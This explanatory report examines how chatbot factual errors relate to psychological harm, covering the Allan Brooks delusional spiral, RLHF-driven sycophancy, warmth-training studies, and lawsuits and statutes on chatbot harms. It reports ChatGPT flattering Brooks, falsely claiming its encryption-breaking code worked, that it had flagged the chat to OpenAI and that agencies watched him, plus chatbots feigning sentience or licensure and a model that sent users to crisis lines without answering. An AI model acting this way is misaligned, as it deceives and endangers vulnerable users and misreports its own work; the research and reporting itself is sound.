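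Psychiatrists name some conditions after their cause, such as substance-induced psychosis. To justify a similar diagnosis for chatbots, they would need good evidence that chatbot use can bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Evidence that those patients recover differently from others would also help. Three apparent cases at one hospital are too few to establish either point.

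The count depends heavily on the definition. The Vanderbilt researchers found 28 cases by including any psychosis that they linked to chatbot use. Requiring the chatbot to have set off the symptoms would have reduced the count to three, and including every patient with delusions about AI would have raised it to 56.

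## Do factual errors and psychological harm cause each other?

A factual error can harm someone psychologically by confirming a false belief, misleading them about the chatbot itself, or giving them wrong advice about treatment or a crisis. In the other direction, some models make more errors when a user sounds sad or states a false belief. But most errors probably upset nobody, and a chatbot can do psychological harm without stating anything false. The main link between the two harms is sycophancy, which can make a reply both wrong and bad for the user.

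### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. He came to believe the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and communications. Hill and Freedman (2025) of the New York Times reconstructed the episode from his chat history in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*.

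Brooks began by asking ChatGPT a harmless question about pi, after his son showed him a video. The conversation moved on to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner of CSET, who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies changed from accurate to flattering. ChatGPT soon described his vague idea about numbers and time as "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, was doubtful. About eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

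The flattery then led to false statements that an expert could have checked. Brooks and ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", according to Futurism, and Brooks asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to attack standard encryption and reported success even though they made little progress. It advised him to warn people and drafted messages, which he sent to security professionals and government agencies. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency answered, asking for evidence. ChatGPT attributed the others' silence to the seriousness of his findings, and later told him a national security agency was probably watching him. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping less and smoking more cannabis.

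He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and it reassured him every time. Finally he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the work for the newspaper, found that it confused technical terms with their everyday meanings.

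Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain ChatGPT's errors. When Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation to continue, both endorsed the supposed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had corrected Brooks when he presented the whole story in a new conversation. The prompts were also worded differently, so the comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that the earlier messages strongly influenced the replies.

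The false replies clearly helped to sustain Brooks's belief, but whether he was ill is less clear. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Either way, his lost sleep and distress were psychological harm. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to replies that were inaccurate, overly flattering and uncorrected, but does not separate their effects.

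### False claims about the chatbot and wrong advice

ChatGPT also misled Brooks about itself, falsely telling him it could work on the problem while he slept. According to Fortune China, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler found that it had also falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A user who believes this may expect a human to step in if something is wrong and may stop looking for help elsewhere.

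Other false claims concern feelings or consciousness. In the logs of 19 people who reported harm, chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) lists romantic delusions and emotional dependence among the reported kinds of case. A chatbot's claim to be conscious might deepen such an attachment or make the user more willing to believe its other claims. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Technological folie à deux* that there is little direct evidence for the second effect. They cite a study of general knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious.

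Wrong advice can do psychological harm even if the user feels nothing for the chatbot. For example, a user with bipolar disorder could relapse after following a reply that wrongly said they could stop taking lithium once they felt well. The man with bromide poisoning also developed psychosis from a physical cause, although the reply he read may have been true.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

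After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of replies and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies favour those that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

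Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the push towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting it. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If correction earned the extra point instead, β = 1 would lower the rate to 8%. A model that never agreed with the belief would not start, because the formula only changes the odds of replies that the model already gives. Better knowledge should therefore offer some protection.

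The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing on 25 April and began withdrawing three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

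The update had done well in the usual tests, and the few users who tried it before release had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. Brooks began his conversation on 6 May, after OpenAI had restored an earlier version, so the withdrawn update can't explain the replies he received.

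Human approval is only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of comparisons in which people chose between two replies. In one collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies, made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. For similar claims in the collection with the 1.5-point overall gap, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

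These results are compatible with Shapira's formula, since strong training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy outside human ratings. They trained a small model with LLM judges whose scoring instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with playing them down. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points. That increase appears when people use the chatbot, so collecting better ratings for training might not remove it.

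### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues argue that both the user's biases and the chatbot's are needed to explain these cases. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions, and attribute human qualities to machines. The chatbot tends to agree, and adapts its replies to the conversation so far. A user who voices a suspicion may therefore receive a reply that supports it, take this as independent confirmation, and express the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply then builds on the firmer version. They expect the danger to be greater for people with psychosis, who may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer people to check their beliefs with.

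They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, who asked whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Higher ratings for a user's message predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.450), and higher ratings for the chatbot's message predicted higher ratings for the user's next one (0.374).

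Multiplied together, these coefficients give about 0.17, so roughly a sixth of an initial rise in the user's paranoia would return to the user through the chatbot's reply. This doesn't mean that paranoia must keep growing. Whether the total grows also depends on how much each side's paranoia carries over from its own previous message.

The simulation shows that two copies of a language model can influence each other in this way. It can't show that people respond as the simulated users did, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative. The lunch example is still useful because the chatbot could not know why the colleagues had gone without the user, and the suspicion could grow without any statement a fact-checker could prove false.

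The paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the comparison is at best figurative. It adds that the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases are unknown. The objection to the name is fair, but the loop requires only that each side's messages affect the other's.

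### Do warmer models make more errors?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Each model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories before and after this training.

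The warm models gave more wrong answers, and the increase depended on what else the user had written.

| What the user sent | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
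| The question, a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports in its abstract that warm models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In one of the paper's examples, most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, while a warm one might describe coughing as an interesting response.

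Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the warm models' errors. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

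Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the training data kept the original replies, without making them warmer or colder. Models trained on this version often did as badly as those trained on the warm one. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual training conversations and short test questions.

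The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, while Ibrahim made cold versions of larger models. When Shi and colleagues used training examples that better matched the tests, the warm models lost much less accuracy. But their scores on a test of honesty under pressure still fell in all three cases, from 50% to 27% for Llama. Warmth training may therefore do some harm by itself, though less to factual accuracy than Ibrahim's results suggest.

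Other evidence is mixed. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play agreeable or disagreeable characters. The agreeable characters were more sycophantic in some models, but equally or less sycophantic in others.

A user's emotions can also raise or lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, honesty improved in all six model versions they tested, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services without answering the medical question. For a distressed person with an urgent question about medication, such a reply could be a serious failure even if every sentence in it were true.

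### When one harm occurs without the other

Most factual errors can't be causing severe psychological harm, or such harm would be far more common. OpenAI's tests in late 2025 found a major error in about one ChatGPT reply in 17, while its detectors found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users each week. If half of users saw a major error in a week and 1% of them developed such signs, the weekly figure would be at least 0.5%, about seven times as high. This doesn't rule out milder effects, such as a few days of worry over a wrong answer about a symptom.

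Accurate answers can also contribute to a crisis, as correct calorie counts might for someone with an eating disorder. They can cause distress even when they help. Brooks described the moment he understood the answer that freed him from his false belief as "totally devastating", though the correction was still much better for him than more reassurance. These arguments rest on reasoning and single cases, so they show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens.

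Other replies can cause psychological harm without containing any factual claims to check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test of GPT-4o in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI lists fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects of the update it withdrew. Users can also become attached to a chatbot that makes no false claims, since the ELIZA effect does not depend on them.

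Testing the same models for factual accuracy and for their replies to delusional users would best show how closely the two problems are related. Shi and colleagues came close to this by testing facts, sycophancy, safety and empathy, but they did not test delusions. In the better-matched training, their warm Llama answered 66% of general knowledge questions correctly, the same as before, but its honesty score fell by almost half. A model's factual accuracy can therefore stay the same while it becomes less truthful under pressure.

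Results from DelusionEval suggest that factual knowledge alone does not keep a model from endorsing delusions. The small model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed them far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost certainly has far more factual knowledge, though the two models' training probably differed in many other ways.

### How far one remedy could reduce both harms

Reducing sycophancy is the most promising single remedy, but the method matters. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in 500 simulated conversations. They checked whether the model gave in to the user or praised them without good reason in 390 conversations, and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected their choices in the other 110. They found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

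They then changed the instructions, telling the models in one version to put accuracy first and in another to be both firm about facts and proportionately warm. The table gives the share of conversations that failed each check for two of the models.

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy | Poor response to feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
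| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Putting accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy in these two models, but it often made them ignore or distort what the user had shared. The balanced instructions avoided this and still cut sycophancy by more than half. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote those instructions to do well on their own scoring rules and tested them only on simulated users, so the improvement may be smaller under other scoring rules or with real users.

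Less sycophancy should reduce the errors a model makes by going along with the user, and the false beliefs those errors reinforce. It would have helped Brooks, but it would do little for someone who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine without suggesting an answer, since the model has nothing to agree with. Better knowledge, web search and a greater willingness to abstain would help that person more, though they wouldn't stop a lonely user from becoming dependent on a chatbot that is always kind and correct.

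## Which laws and lawsuits address which harm?

Someone who sues over a false statement must prove different things from someone who sues over a psychological injury. A man falsely called a murderer by a chatbot has to show that the statement is false and, in a defamation case, that somebody else read it. The family of a user who died by suicide has to show that a fault in the chatbot or in the company's conduct helped cause the death, but not that any reply was false. Courts have decided several cases about false statements. On psychological harm, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of US court records up to 25 October, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

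| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Must someone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation (US) | A false statement of fact about the claimant reached someone else through the defendant's fault | Usually |
| Data accuracy (EU) | Personal data about the claimant are wrong | No |
| Misleading claims to consumers | The company's conduct was likely to mislead | Usually not, if a state sues |
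| Product defect | The product was defective and the defect caused an injury | Yes |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused an injury | Yes |
| Failure to warn | An adequate warning would have prevented the injury | Yes |

### False statements about people

Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost one of the earliest defamation cases against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the statement. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and he conceded that he had lost nothing.

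Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may do better on that last point. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Claimants who only want a statement stopped may need to prove less. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order that barred xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, from repeating a false statement that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact.

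ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his children. He would struggle to win an American-style defamation case because he is the only person known to have received the reply. The privacy group noyb therefore based his complaint on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. The regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone else read the story or that it harmed him.

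The remedy is harder to apply to a language model than to a customer database, because a model has no field for a fact such as a birthday that an employee can edit. An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain answers about the person but could not correct the date.

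### False advice and false advertising

Neither defamation nor data protection law would help the man who poisoned himself with bromide, because the reply he read was not about a person. People who suffer losses by following wrong advice have to rely on other rules, such as negligent misrepresentation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and that the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about C$800, including interest and fees.

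That case was easy to prove because the airline had published the correct policy on the same website and the loss was the difference between two fares. A person harmed by a general-purpose chatbot's advice about mushrooms may have a harder case. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A chatbot company might argue that its replies are also ideas, although it made the system that wrote them, while the publisher only printed another person's book.

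Consumer law can also apply to a company's accuracy claims. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records, settled with Texas over advertisements claiming a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Texas did not have to show that a false summary had injured a patient. The case depended on how the company had defined and measured hallucinations, so a vague definition can cause legal problems as well as scientific ones.

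### What the Garcia ruling decided

The most important ruling on psychological harm came in a case that never reached trial. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she alleged that the app's design caused his death. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, to dismiss the case.

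At that stage a US judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. On 20 May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for product defect, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. She dismissed Alphabet from the case. She also rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and because it had been directed at Garcia's son, not at her. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had alleged that it contributed technology to the product and knowingly helped to distribute it.

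The parties disputed whether an app is a "product", since American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not the information in it. Garcia objected to content, namely sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also to the app's design, including the lack of age checks, the absence of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to block indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

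This distinction lets courts consider a dangerous design without making companies liable for every disturbing idea. It is easiest to apply to age checks, which don't depend on what the characters say. Human mannerisms are harder to classify. When a character tells a boy that it loves him, the sentence is expression, but the company also chose to build characters that talk this way. A trial would have had to settle how much of the alleged harm came from the expression and how much from the design.

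The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive in the same way. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. This left open whether chatbot output is protected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

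In one of the surviving claims, Garcia alleged that characters falsely insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that her son believed the characters were real, but not that he believed the therapists were licensed. A false statement can therefore be part of a case about psychological harm, but the claimant must connect it to what the user believed and the harm they suffered.

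### How the family suits ended

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families, including Garcia's (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Moen reports that Garcia permanently withdrew her claims on 15 October, after the necessary court approvals, and that a Texas case brought by two parents ended on 21 October. The settlement terms are not in the court record, and no judge or jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

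These October dates come from Moen, whose reading of the court records was published by an app company. Major news organisations also reported Character.ai's bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to settle five cases, hoped to sell itself by the end of the year and would otherwise close the platform. Moen dates the filing to 12 October, while CNN dates it to 13 October.

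Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but states can usually go on enforcing safety and consumer laws. On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in a notice that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' chats, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The notice reserved the states' right to object but was not a lawsuit.

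Families have sued the makers of general-purpose chatbots, often over the chatbots' design. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a November 2026 case about a version of Gemini on school-issued laptops. The parents allege that the chatbot drew their healthy 13-year-old into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide.

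### Why causation is hard to prove

The claim that the girl had been healthy matters because a company can respond that something else caused the injury. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even the full conversation can't show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

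An American claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some courts have estimated this from studies of large groups. If r is the risk among people who were exposed divided by the risk among similar people who were not, the share of cases among the exposed that the exposure caused is

(r − 1) / r.

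If psychological crises were 1.5 times as common among heavy chatbot users as among otherwise similar people, chatbots would have caused a third of the heavy users' crises. The share exceeds half only when this ratio, r, is above 2. This calculation assumes that the comparison is fair and that heavy chatbot use causes new crises without hastening or preventing others. Nobody has a reliable value of r for chatbots.

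Even a good estimate would describe only an average user. A transcript in which a chatbot talked someone out of calling a relative could greatly strengthen the case for causation, while a record of several earlier suicide attempts could weaken it. A chatbot may also count as a cause of an injury that an illness or a bereavement helped bring about, since the law does not require an injury to have only one cause.

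Claimants also have to link the injury to the particular fault they allege. If the alleged fault is a missing age check, they must show that a check would have kept the child off the app or made it safer, although many children get around such checks. If it is a missing warning, they must show that someone would probably have acted on one. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed, but Garcia would have needed evidence at trial.

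### The state suits against OpenAI

States can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over deception. Under most state consumer-protection laws, an attorney general must show that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair, but doesn't have to prove that it injured a particular person. Florida sued OpenAI under its consumer law in June 2026, according to Moen. *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Texas followed on 23 October.

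The suits combine complaints about false or dangerous information with complaints about psychological effects and marketing. The table sorts the reported allegations in three of the suits. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

| State | False or dangerous information | Psychological effects | Marketing and self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Dangerous medical advice | Encouraging paranoia and coaching people towards suicide or violence | Pretending to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people |
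| Arizona | No details reported | Encouraging teenagers to confide in ChatGPT and sometimes to keep things from parents, friends or the authorities | No details reported |
| Texas | Unreliable answers | Promoting self-harm and being addictive to children | Misrepresenting ChatGPT as reliable, as safe and as having human emotions |

The Texas allegations come mostly from the petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The allegation about addiction comes from Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The same conduct can belong in more than one column. A chatbot that claims to have feelings is making a false statement about itself, and Texas alleges that such claims are meant to win users' trust and keep them talking. Proving deception would require showing that the claim was misleading, while proving that the chatbot made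 people dependent would require evidence about those people.

According to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Texas seeks an end to misleading advertisements, up to $10,000 per violation, an order barring minors from ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Unusually, it also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate at the time. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that his campaign had financial backing from Elon Musk, a competitor of Altman's. These facts may help explain the suit's timing, but they don't affect whether its allegations are true.

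OpenAI responded to the eight suits of 14 October by saying that ChatGPT already had protections for children and that the company would continue to improve them. A spokesperson added that OpenAI was committed to working with states on "pragmatic AI policies", according to the Associated Press. OpenAI did not answer the individual allegations in these statements.

If a state wins, the judgment may establish only that OpenAI misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis or suicide. A loss would not show that ChatGPT is harmless, since the state might only have failed to prove that a particular advertisement was misleading.

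### What the new statutes require

Lawmakers have mostly focused on psychological harm and left falsehoods to older laws. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 US states in 2026. Its summary gives 16 as the number of bills signed into law, but another passage gives 16 as the number of states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors, partly because a White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety.

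California and New York had already passed laws in 2025. The table compares them with two EU measures.

| Law | Main requirement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | A published plan for handling suicidal thoughts, and disclosure that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user might think it human | Injured users |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | A plan for handling suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to all users that they are not talking to a human | The state attorney general |
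| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation in force since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Public authorities |
| EU product liability directive, for products released after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injuries that defective products cause, including software | Injured people |

California requires companies to remind users every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human, but only if the company knows the user is a minor. A user injured because a company broke the law can claim at least $1,000 per violation. New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, whatever the user's age. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

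Both laws apply to companion chatbots, so lawmakers have to decide which products count. JCOTS argues that a separate category makes little sense, because people also use ChatGPT and Gemini for company and the risks come from the same models and design features. It recommends that Virginia regulate features such as sycophancy and the prolonging of conversations, not the content of replies. This resembles Conway's distinction between a defect in the app and the ideas expressed in it, and it has the same weakness. A regulator can hardly decide whether a chatbot is sycophantic without reading its replies, though it can require a crisis plan without judging content.

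The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to any AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can be psychological. A separate clause bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An ordinary false answer would not break either rule. A chatbot might break one of them if it pretended to be in pain to keep a lonely user paying, but the authorities would still have to show that the technique had distorted the user's choice. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

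The new product liability directive does more to help injured people. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". This would include a diagnosed depressive illness but probably not a week of sadness after an app changed a companion's personality. It would not cover someone whose only harm from a false statement was a lost job offer or a fine.

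The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or causal link, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company can try to disprove it. This could considerably help a family suing over a chatbot, but they would still need evidence that the defect probably contributed to the illness.

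It is less clear whether the directive will cover wrong advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product, which follows a 2021 decision by the EU's highest court. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes. One reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company could argue that the reply was only information, and the user could respond that the software was defective because it produced dangerous answers. Courts have yet to decide between these arguments.

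### Could "not human" reminders make distress worse?

The case for reminders is strongest when a user has been deceived about what the chatbot is. If a clear notice had said that "Big sis Billie" was not a real woman, the man who set out to visit it might have stayed home. Reminders are also inexpensive and easy to check, unlike a duty to prevent emotional dependence.

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human could be ineffective or harmful. Many people who confide in chatbots already know this, and some confide in them because they expect less judgment or gossip than from a person. A reminder may make a distressed user feel more alone by drawing attention to the lack of human company. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo drew on earlier research into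 chatbots and loneliness and did not test the reminders that the new laws require.

The cases described earlier suggest that reminders have limits even when they do no damage. When Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. Allan Brooks used ChatGPT enough that he would have seen a three-hourly notice many times, but his mistaken belief was about mathematics, not about whether ChatGPT was human. A student who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night would never see a three-hour notice, however dependent they became.

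Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want chatbots to pretend to be human, but they want researchers to find out when reminding users that a chatbot is not human helps and when it hurts. A reminder during a chat about the weather may have a very different effect from the same reminder after a user has described being abandoned. New York's rule times reminders by the clock, regardless of what the user has just written.

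## Why are the two harms so often treated as one?

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies behind chatbots, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Perplexity, demanding action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A footnote defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and extends the term to anthropomorphic outputs. This definition covers both a wrong birthday and a chatbot's declaration of love. Psychiatrists use "delusional" to describe a person's beliefs, but the letter uses it to describe text, whatever the reader believes.

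The definition is much wider than the evidence in the letter. The attorneys general list nine harms. One is a poisoning, taken from the bromide case, in which the chatbot's reply may have been true. The others are deaths, suicides, a murder-suicide, domestic violence, hospital stays for psychosis and delusional spirals. The attorneys general also quote seven replies in which the chatbot either presents itself as a real being or assures users that they are sane or have built something real. None of these replies is an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date or dose.

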